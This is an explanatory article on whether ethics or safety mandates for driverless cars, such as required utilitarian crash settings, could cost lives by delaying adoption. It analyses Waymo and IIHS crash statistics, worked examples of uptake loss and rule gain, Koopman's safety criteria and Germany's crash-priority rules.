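# When an ethics or safety mandate slows the adoption of a safer technology

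## The argument that an ethics rule can cost lives

Governments often attach conditions to a new technology before they let people use it. A drug must pass trials, for example, or a machine must follow a moral standard when it decides who bears a risk. These ethics or safety mandates are meant to make the technology less harmful, but they can also raise its price, delay it or make it less attractive, so that fewer people use it. If the technology is safer than what it replaces even without the mandate, people who go without it continue to face the older, larger risk, and some of them die as a result. Whether those deaths outnumber the ones the mandate prevents varies from one mandate to another.

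This argument became known through driverless cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) asked Americans how such a car should behave when a crash is certain to hurt somebody. In one scenario, the car can drive on and kill several pedestrians, or swerve into an obstacle and kill its own passenger. A car with a *utilitarian setting* minimises total deaths, even if that means killing its passenger, while one with a *self-protective setting* puts its occupants first. Respondents approved of utilitarian cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in self-protective ones, and they were less willing to buy a driverless car if the law imposed the utilitarian setting. The researchers concluded that such a law "may paradoxically increase casualties by postponing the adoption of a safer technology".

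### The premises

The paper makes the argument in a couple of sentences, but the full version needs seven premises, all of them empirical except the last.

1. Driverless cars cause fewer deaths per mile than the human drivers they replace. (Empirical.)
2. Driverless cars with the utilitarian setting cause fewer deaths per mile than driverless cars with the self-protective setting. (Empirical.)
3. Left to choose, few buyers would take the utilitarian setting, so only a rule would make it common. (Empirical.)
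4. Under such a rule fewer people would travel in driverless cars, or they would start later. (Empirical.)
5. Those people would travel in human-driven cars instead. (Empirical.)
6. The deaths that result from their staying with human drivers outnumber the deaths that the utilitarian setting prevents. (Empirical.)
7. A rule that raises the total number of deaths is a bad rule, unless something other than lives speaks for it. (Moral.)

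Therefore, unless there is such a further reason, governments should not impose the utilitarian setting, at least not in a form that deters buyers.

Bonnefon and colleagues are more cautious. They write that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive, and they ask carmakers and regulators to look for a way round the problem. Their caution is right, because their surveys bear only on what people would approve of and buy. The surveys record *stated preference*, which is what people say they would do rather than what they have been seen to do, and the researchers warn that attitudes at the very beginning of a public issue may not last. For the safety of driverless cars, they relied on a forecast that the cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. The argument depends on the delay causing more deaths than the utilitarian setting would prevent. In 2016 this was only a possibility,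 because they did not estimate how many lives the setting would save or how long the delay would be.

They conceded that crashes that force a choice between passengers and pedestrians may be exceedingly rare. This strengthens the argument, because a rule about such rare dilemmas can save few lives. They also suggested that the dilemmas' emotional force will still give them disproportionate weight in people's decisions about the cars. A rule could then put off many buyers to address a handful of crashes.

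That reasoning depends on the doubtful assumption that the rule matters only in dramatic crashes. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, note that most of these decisions will be probabilistic trade-offs in manoeuvres where the risk is small. In UCI School of Social Ecology's *Driverless cars come with ethical tradeoffs* (2017), Shariff gives the everyday example of a driver who edges away from a heavy lorry and closer to a cyclist, which shifts some risk from the driver to the cyclist. A rule that covered how cars distribute risk on every trip might save many more lives than a rule about swerving into walls.

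### Why a rule looks necessary

Almost everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. Each person therefore gains when other people's cars are utilitarian, because those cars will sacrifice their own passenger to spare a group of pedestrians. Each person also gains when their own car is self-protective. A buyer who thinks only of personal safety will choose the self-protective setting whatever everyone else has bought. If the other cars are utilitarian, the buyer is safer as a pedestrian without accepting the same risk as a passenger. If the other cars are self-protective, buying a utilitarian one means accepting a risk for others that they don't accept in return. When all buyers reason this way, every car is self-protective, and more people die than if every car were utilitarian.

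Social scientists call this kind of situation a *social dilemma*. People are tempted to *free-ride*, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without showing any themselves. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everybody. Bonnefon and colleagues cite laws that require children to be vaccinated before they start school. Parents who object are trying to protect their own child from a risk they perceive, but they raise the risk to other children. Environmental rules address a similar conflict between private convenience and common harm.

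### Why it may backfire

Without a law on crash settings, a buyer can choose a utilitarian driverless car, a self-protective driverless car or an ordinary car with a person at the wheel. A law that mandates utilitarian settings removes only the second option. Anyone who dislikes the thought of riding in a machine that might sacrifice them can keep driving. That won't produce utilitarian choices in a crash, because human drivers react in a split second, as Shariff and colleagues observe, and nobody can expect them to follow a principle they worked out beforehand. It also keeps ordinary human error on the road. *The moral psychology of AI and the ethical opt-out problem*, a later book chapter, calls this the "ethical opt-out". People can decline a machine whose ethics they reject, and even the best moral program has no effect if nobody uses it.

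The vaccination law is a *use mandate*, a rule that people must use a technology. The crash-setting law is a *product mandate*, a rule on how a technology must be built or behave, which leaves people free not to use it. Seat belts have come under both, since one law can require manufacturers to fit belts and another can require people to wear them. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, described American road policy as moving from engineered safety features towards control of what drivers do, including compulsory belt use in several states. The argument that an ethics rule costs lives is about product mandates, because they can push people away from the safer option. A use mandate pushes people towards it, though some will disobey.

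A *performance threshold* is a product mandate that bars a technology from deployment until its makers have shown a set level of safety. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) argue that the most extreme threshold, requiring driverless cars to be perfectly safe, would sacrifice thousands of people whom imperfect cars could have saved by arriving a little sooner.

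Product mandates slowed the spread of better machines long before anyone proposed ethics rules for cars. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews American rules that hold new equipment to stricter standards than old. Such a rule raises the price of new cars, so some owners keep their old ones longer, and old cars pollute more. Stavins reports one economist's estimate of the effects of the 1981 emission standards, based on their cost and on how car sales and scrapping respond to prices. By this estimate, the standards cut new-car sales by between 2% and 5% over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbons by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. After six years, all three had declined, and by 1990 hydrocarbon emissions were 15% lower than they would have been without the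 standards.

A rule can therefore work against its own purpose for a while. In this case the effect was small and passed as the old cars wore out. There are two reasons for caution in applying the finding to driverless cars. The emission standards deterred buyers through price, and dislike of a car's ethics may affect buyers quite differently. Also, however well a rule performs later, it cannot reverse deaths that occur in the early years of a delay.

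### The quantities that decide the matter

A new technology's *substitute* is what people use instead of it. Regulators easily forget about it. Whipple quotes Peter Huber's remark that most new products "substitute for" older ones and do not simply add to the total risk. A new power station, for instance, displaces output from older and dirtier plants. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, gives the reverse case, in which a ban on asbestos may lead companies to use something more dangerous. But the substitute is not always worse. Stavins cites a study of American power stations between 1969 and 1983 in which environmental regulation slowed the replacement of plants, raising their age by more than 22%, but a plant's age mostly had no significant effect on its emissions.

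A technology is *net-safer* if it causes fewer deaths and serious injuries per unit of use than its substitute, counting everyone affected. A net-safer technology can still cause some harm. Whipple notes that seat belts occasionally trap people in burning or sinking cars, yet they remain clearly worth wearing. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) quotes much the same test from Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles, which makes licensing unjustifiable unless the system is expected to cause less harm than human driving.

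*Uptake* is the share of a use that the new technology serves, such as the share of miles driven or of patients treated. Three further quantities then settle how a mandate comes out:

- The *safety gain* is the fraction of the substitute's deaths that the new technology avoids per unit of use, before any mandate.
- The *rule gain* is the fraction of the new technology's remaining deaths that the mandated behaviour prevents.
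- The *uptake loss* is the proportional fall in uptake that the mandate causes.

Suppose 1,000 people a year would die on a country's roads if humans drove every mile. Driverless cars halve the deaths per mile and would cover half the miles if there were no rule on their behaviour. Such a rule would prevent one in ten of the deaths they cause.

| Situation | Driverless share of miles | Deaths on human-driven miles | Deaths on driverless miles | Total deaths |
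|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Rule, same uptake | 50% | 500 | 225 | 725 |
| Rule, slightly lower uptake | 48% | 520 | 216 | 736 |
| Rule, uptake down by a fifth | 40% | 600 | 180 | 780 |

The rule still saves 14 people a year if the driverless share slips to 48%, but if the share drops to 40%, the rule leads to 30 more deaths than it prevents. The *break-even*, the uptake loss at which a mandate causes as many deaths as it prevents, lies somewhere between these two cases.

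The result also depends on how many deaths the rule prevents and how much safer driverless cars are than human drivers. If the rule prevents only one in a hundred driverless-car deaths, as it might if it covered only rare dilemmas, a fall in the driverless share from 50% to 49% raises total deaths above 750. If the rule prevents one in ten but driverless cars are only a tenth safer than human drivers, total deaths are 950 without the rule and 924 with it, even if the rule cuts the driverless share from 50% to 40%. The argument against the rule is therefore strongest when the technology is already far safer than the alternative and the rule adds little.

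Uptake loss is the hardest of the three to estimate, partly because other things besides a mandate slow adoption. Shariff and colleagues expect heavily reported crashes to frighten buyers, provoke restrictive laws and raise liability costs, with or without an ethics rule. They also warn that self-protective cars risk public outrage. A rule that prevented the outrage might put more driverless cars on the road, which would make the loss negative.

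### Aligned behaviour, and what counts besides lives

*Aligned behaviour* here means conduct that matches a moral or social standard that people have set for the machine, whether or not the standard is a good one. The utilitarian setting is one such standard. Another might require a car to leave cyclists a minimum distance. Choosing a standard is hard because people want one kind of car as citizens and another as consumers. Science News' *Moral dilemma could put brakes on driverless cars* quotes the philosopher Joshua Greene, who wrote that people must make their values clear and consistent before they can put them into machines. A government could also decline to choose and permit a *personal ethical setting*, a crash priority that the owner or user picks. That would keep reluctant buyers in the market, but it would bring back the free-riding, and Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer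 who knowingly picked a setting would be to blame for its results.

A mandate should be judged first by its effect on lives, because saving them is usually its stated purpose, but there can be other reasons for one. One is the distribution of a machine's errors, as well as their number. The 2024 review by Bonnefon and colleagues gives the example of cars that are less likely to detect pedestrians than to detect other road users. Another is consent. Whipple describes an analysis of nine systems for controlling discharges from French nuclear plants. In eight of them, the workers who installed or monitored the system received a larger radiation dose than the public was spared. Whipple sees nothing inherently wrong in that, since workers and the public face their risks under different conditions of information, consent and compensation. One could defend a utilitarian car on similar grounds, because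 its passenger, unlike the pedestrian, chose to get in. A government may accept some extra deaths for a reason like this, but it should know roughly how many.

To find out whether a rule leads to more deaths than it prevents, an analyst first checks that the technology is safer than what it replaces, then estimates how many lives the rule itself saves. The next step is to estimate how much the rule reduces uptake. Surveys can suggest a figure, and the record of seat belt and vaccine mandates can help correct it. The analyst then finds out what people use instead and how much uptake the rule wins back through trust. These figures let the analyst calculate the balance of lives and, if the rule does more harm than good, look for a version that reduces uptake less. The same steps apply, with much more guesswork, to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The analyst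 can say in general when the argument holds and when it fails only after working through these steps.

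## Checking that the technology is safer than what it replaces

The case against an ethics rule for driverless cars fails if the cars are no safer than human drivers. When Bonnefon and colleagues raised the problem in 2016, they had only a forecast of the safety gain. Driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles on American streets, so analysts can now estimate the gain from crash records. Nearly all the usable records come from Waymo. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. There is much less evidence about deaths, freeway driving and other companies' cars.

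### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. In the United States, the crash counts come from reports that companies running automated cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA does not require these companies to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own count of miles driven without a human driver, which had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026.

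The analyst then decides which crashes to count. Companies report bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag.

The next step is to estimate the human benchmark, the rate at which people crash on similar streets. Waymo's researchers use police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars run, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. This weighting can matter a good deal. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after a commercial service began in San Francisco, the cars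 moved into busier areas, where the expected human crash rate was more than 30% above the county average.

Crash rates can count either crashes or crashed vehicles, and the two are easy to confuse. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 makes the fleet look much more dangerous than it is.

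Police records also miss many crashes by human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If so, the analyst has to multiply the recorded human rate by about 1.47 (100/68) to correct for the missing crashes. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes as a whole, but not for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The last step is to calculate a confidence interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count, usually at a 95% level. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so chance barely affects their rate. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of crashes in the driverless fleet.

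### Waymo's results

The table gives crashes per million miles through June 2026, for Waymo's cars and for the human benchmark.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Serious injury or death: Waymo / human | Difference | Any injury: Waymo / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | −90% | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | −94% | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% |
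| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | −100% | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | −100% | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | −100% | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | −95% | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% |

The 95% reduction means three serious crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95% confidence interval around a count of three runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. That is an impressive result, but it is based on very few crashes. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

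Records of zero serious crashes also need careful interpretation. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles driven in Atlanta, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have had a 15% chance of having none. The figure for injuries of any severity is more reliable because it is based on far more crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, that reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

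Waymo's advantage is greatest in crashes at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 compared with an expected 169), which make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A self-driving car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front by driving carefully, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

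### An independent check

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and descriptions of its crashes.

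Waymo scales up the count of human crashes, but Teoh and colleagues instead leave out driverless crashes that people would not normally report. They read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but generally did not if a person complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 159 of 736 crashes to be at least possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

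Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

| Area | Waymo miles, 2021–2024 (millions) | Police-reportable crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | −71% | −77% |
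| Austin | 0.6 | +3% | none recorded |

Waymo's 95% and IIHS's 68% differ mainly because the first covers crashes causing serious injury or death, while the second includes crashes with only minor property damage. For injuries of any severity, the two sources nearly agree, at 82% and 81%. Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes and riskier streets, so its rates for both its own vehicles and human drivers are about two and a half times IIHS's. Because the two sources reach almost the same ratio from different assumptions, together they are better evidence than either result alone.

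The weak result in San Francisco probably reflects the benchmark more than the cars. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland, while Waymo operated mostly within the city. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that crashes are reported to the police inconsistently. The IIHS figures fit that explanation. About 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, against 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in the Bay Area go unrecorded. For injury crashes, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was close to its advantage elsewhere. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, too few to support much of a conclusion.

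### Too few miles to count deaths

The argument is about deaths, but no driverless fleet has driven far enough for anyone to measure its death rate well. According to Scanlon and colleagues, 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce about 3.3 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 4% chance of driving that far without a death, and a 16% chance of having at most one.

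Suppose that driverless cars halve the death rate, so that the expected number of deaths over a billion miles is six instead of 12. The 95% interval around a count of six runs from 2.2 to 13.1, which includes 12, so a billion miles is too few to show the difference. At two billion miles the expected counts are 12 and 24, and the interval around 12 ends at about 21, which excludes 24. A larger effect can be detected in fewer miles, and if the cars prevent 80% of deaths, half a billion might be enough.

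The national average is only a rough guide to city streets. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so it differs from a death rate.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in roughly one fatal crash over the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

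Waymo concedes that it has not driven enough miles to test its effect on deaths separately, and offers a simulation instead. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo built the test, and simulated traffic may leave out conditions that would have caused the real car to make mistakes.

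For now, an analyst has to assume that deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries. Northeastern Global News (2025) quotes a researcher who accepted that Waymo's cars seem no deadlier than human drivers but thought it "a leap" to call them safer. That caution still makes sense for deaths, but the evidence on injuries now supports calling the cars safer.

### Other companies and other roads

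A law on crash settings would apply to every driverless car, but Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, and ten for Amazon's Zoox. Without mileage, nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates and judge whether these counts are high or low.

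The evidence on Tesla is no better. The Center for Auto Safety's November podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) mentions recent incidents involving Tesla's Cybercab but gives no crash rate. The technology company Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly in China, where NHTSA's reporting order does not apply.

Even without mileage data, the kinds of crash that each group has can be compared. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this for all operators that report to NHTSA, using a language model to classify the crash descriptions. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up much smaller shares of driverless crashes than of human ones. Automated cars were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle. The ratio was similar when Waymo, the dominant operator, was excluded, though that estimate was far less certain. These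 results suggest that some strengths may extend beyond Waymo. They cannot show that any other company's cars crash less often, because a fleet could have a smaller share of these crashes and still have a high overall crash rate.

Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study also both leave out freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data took place. Waymo has since begun driving on them. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called this an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and its cars still run on California's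 surface streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that the company has restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviews its performance.

The ban does not contradict the city-street figures, but it shows why an analyst should not apply them to freeways. Nor should an analyst apply them to new cities or climates, because Waymo now operates in 15 cities but publishes comparisons for five areas, none of which gets much snow.

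A sensible estimate of Waymo's safety gain on familiar city streets is therefore about 80%, which both methods support for injuries. The data on serious injuries suggest a larger gain. No comparable estimate exists for driverless cars in general, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with much lower values, including zero, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### The drivers displaced and the miles added

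The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in 20-year-old cars, but a robotaxi may replace a sober professional in a recent model. Waymo says no public data allows a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so vehicle age seems to explain little of the gap.

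The skill of the drivers whom Waymo replaces could matter more. If they crash half as often as average, the reduction in serious crashes falls only from 95% to 90%, but the reduction in police-reportable crashes falls from 68% to about 37%. A poor choice of benchmark is therefore more likely to change the conclusion when the measured gain is moderate than when it is very large.

Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate is lower even if it drives no better. Jang found injuries in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is a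 good reason to doubt that empty seats explain the whole result.

It does not settle how much extra driving the service creates. Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Those miles carry risk but take nobody anywhere. To allow for them, let *r* be the driverless crash rate divided by the human one, and *k* the number of driverless miles needed to replace one human-driven mile. The safety gain, *s*, is then:

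s = 1 − (r × k)

If *r* is 0.18, as in Waymo's injury data, and one driverless mile replaces each human mile, the gain is 82%. If replacing a human mile takes one and a half driverless miles, the gain falls to 73%. Waymo argues that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall. That understates its case, because at these rates more than five driverless miles would have to replace each human mile.

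The formula covers only trips that people would otherwise have made by car. A passenger who switches from a bus or train to a robotaxi may face more risk, since buses and trains are much safer than cars. Others will make trips they would not otherwise have made, which adds risk but also gives them something they value.

### Who gets hurt

A technology could reduce total injuries by protecting its passengers and endangering everyone else. To guard against this, Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. Its current data include crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, though the Center for Auto Safety episode mentions critics who object that Waymo's statistics exclude them. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65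 expected.

Teoh and colleagues found that self-driving cars crashed with cyclists at a rate 19% higher than human drivers did. But that estimate was based on only three crashes, and its uncertainty interval ran from 62% lower to well over three times the human rate. Waymo's longer record suggests that self-driving cars are unlikely to shift harm onto cyclists on city streets.

The human benchmark includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so leaving such crashes out of only the company's record would bias the comparison. Counting them can still seem unfair to the company. In August 2026, for example, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

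Crash counts leave out some harm. Waymo omits crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle, because police data omit such crashes for human drivers too. Its count would miss a crash in which a robotaxi made other cars swerve into each other, or a patient's death caused by a stalled robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

### Whether fewer deaths is enough

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the industry asks too little of itself. Engineers say a self-driving car has a *positive risk balance* when it presents no more risk overall than a human-driven one. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls this "table stakes", the least anyone should expect.

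Koopman argues from an extreme thought experiment in which every American car becomes driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But each of the 10,000 is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Most people would find that intolerable, even with 30,000 fewer deaths. Koopman concludes that safety also depends on *risk hot spots*, patterns of harm that share a cause or fall on a vulnerable group. Driving into closed construction areas is one of his examples.

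Koopman would therefore require a car to meet all of several minimum standards. It should have a positive risk balance, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver does, and not put any identifiable group at substantially greater risk. It should have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall, obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to, and do nothing for which a human driver would lose their licence. It should follow the industry's safety and security standards. Finally, its arrival should not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, and he would measure that danger by harm per person, not per mile.

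The usual reply is that more people die if we wait for better cars. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Koopman partly agrees. Once a car has passed the test of positive risk balance, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement on that measure. But the car must still meet his other standards, and he does not let a good score on one make up for failing another.

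That last step is hard to defend in every case. In Koopman's own example, keeping the cars off the road until they stopped hitting children would mean 30,000 more deaths for each year of delay. A regulator might still choose to do it, because of who the victims are, but would need to take those deaths into account. Koopman's argument is stronger when a hot spot is a sign of deaths that don't yet appear in the statistics. A car that runs red lights without hitting anyone may have been lucky so far. He also expects such behaviour to turn the public against the cars, which would affect uptake.

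In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a related objection that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that cancer would have killed people anyway. The comparison is fair as a point about consent, since pedestrians never enrolled in a trial of driverless cars. It is weaker as an objection to counting deaths, because trials exist to compare what happens to patients with and without the drug.

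A regulator can often restrict a technology where its risks are concentrated and keep its benefits elsewhere. California's ban keeps Waymo's cars off the roads where they entered construction zones but still allows them on the streets where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

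## Working out how many lives the mandated behaviour would save

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, a rule on their behaviour can prevent only some of the deaths that still happen in their crashes. The fraction of those deaths it prevents is the rule gain. An analyst estimates it by checking which of the cars' likely crashes would end differently under the rule. The gain is probably close to zero for a rule about whom to sacrifice, but it may be quite large for a rule about how to drive.

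### The calculation

The rule gain, *m*, is the product of two fractions:

m = a × b

Here *a* is the share of the technology's remaining deaths that happen in situations the rule covers, and *b* is the share of those deaths that the rule would prevent, after subtracting any new deaths it causes. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 50%, the rule gain is 10%. In the country imagined earlier, where 250 people a year die on driverless miles, the rule would save 25 lives a year.

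An analyst can easily overstate the rule gain by crediting the rule with things that carmakers would do anyway. If a company's cars already stop at red lights, a law requiring them to stop saves no lives. The analyst should also hold the number of driverless miles fixed. A rule that takes driverless cars off the road prevents the crashes they would have had, but their passengers then travel some other way, and that effect belongs under uptake loss.

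Most of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed for driverless cars are of four kinds:

- A *crash-priority rule* sets whom the car must protect when it cannot avoid hurting somebody.
- A *conduct rule* covers ordinary driving, such as obeying traffic law and yielding to pedestrians.
- A performance threshold bars cars until they meet a safety standard.
- An *operator requirement* puts a person in the car who can take over from it.

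### Crash-priority rules

Germany has the best-known rules of this kind. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, drew up 20 rules for automated vehicles. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 states that no one can standardise a real choice between one life and another in advance. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between victims by features such as age or gender. It adds that "it is also prohibited to offset victims against one another", but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

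Parliament turned only some of this into law. According to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, the Act on Autonomous Driving came into force on 28 July 2021. It requires an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It contains no general ban on offsetting victims and no duty to save the larger number. A 2022 decree added that a car may not rank the safety of people outside it below that of its occupants, which rules out a self-protective setting but does not require a utilitarian one.

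These provisions can change who dies only if the car is certain to hurt somebody, detects this in time and can still control whom it hits. This seldom happens at city speeds. On a dry road, a car can brake or turn at about 7 metres per second squared. If we ignore reaction time, a car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop and about 10 metres to move two metres sideways. Swerving therefore works better than braking only if the pedestrians are between 10 and 13 metres away. Even then, braking would slow the car to 14 mph or less before it hit them, and most pedestrians survive a collision at that speed.

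At 60 mph, the car needs about 51 metres to stop but only 20 to swerve. If it brakes for people 20 metres ahead, it still hits them at about 47 mph. Deadly forced choices therefore arise mostly on fast roads, where there are few pedestrians, or in cars whose brakes have failed.

Experiments usually leave out the chance that a victim survives. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues put 189 people in a virtual car that had to hit one group or another. Some participants said afterwards that the car had been going too slowly to kill anyone. One chose to drive into a group of people instead of off a cliff because they thought the group would be injured but not killed.

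Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, object to the certainty in these scenarios. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of judgements about whom a car should spare. Its designers assumed that the car could recognise everybody and predict with certainty who would die, and acknowledged that both assumptions were technologically unrealistic. A real car can only estimate the probabilities roughly, and it has little time to select from more than two options.

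Uncertainty also means a sacrifice rule could kill people without saving anyone. Suppose a car's sensors mistake blowing rubbish for a group of children, and the car swerves into a wall, killing its passenger. If false alarms like this are as common as real dilemmas, *b* could be zero or negative.

Driving records are consistent with forced choices being rare, but they don't prove it. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and only 16 of those injured a pedestrian or cyclist. Even if none of the 16 involved a forced choice, the true rate of forced choices could be as high as one in 90 million miles. That is close to the rate at which people die on American roads, so having no forced choices over this distance would not show that they account for few deaths. The stronger evidence that they are rare is the number of conditions that must all hold at once for one to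 occur.

Multiplying the probabilities of those conditions gives a rough estimate. Suppose that every car would protect its passenger if there were no rule, and that a fifth of the people who die in driverless-car crashes are pedestrians or cyclists. Suppose also that one in 20 of those pedestrians and cyclists dies in a crash that kills two of them, and that in one in ten of these crashes the car could have swerved and killed a lone passenger instead. Then *a* is 0.1%. The rule gain is half of that, 0.05%, because one person dies instead of two. With 250 deaths a year, the rule would save one life every eight years. These inputs are guesses, but even if *a* is ten times higher, the rule gain is only half a percent.

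### Conduct rules

Shariff's example of the lorry and the cyclist showed that a car can make a moral choice without facing a dilemma. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, summarise Patrick Lin's argument that decisions about braking and following distance are also moral choices. They also describe Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids's view that designers should share risk fairly among road users instead of writing rules for whom to sacrifice. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a warning that focusing on crash dilemmas could make cars less safe by diverting attention from ordinary traffic.

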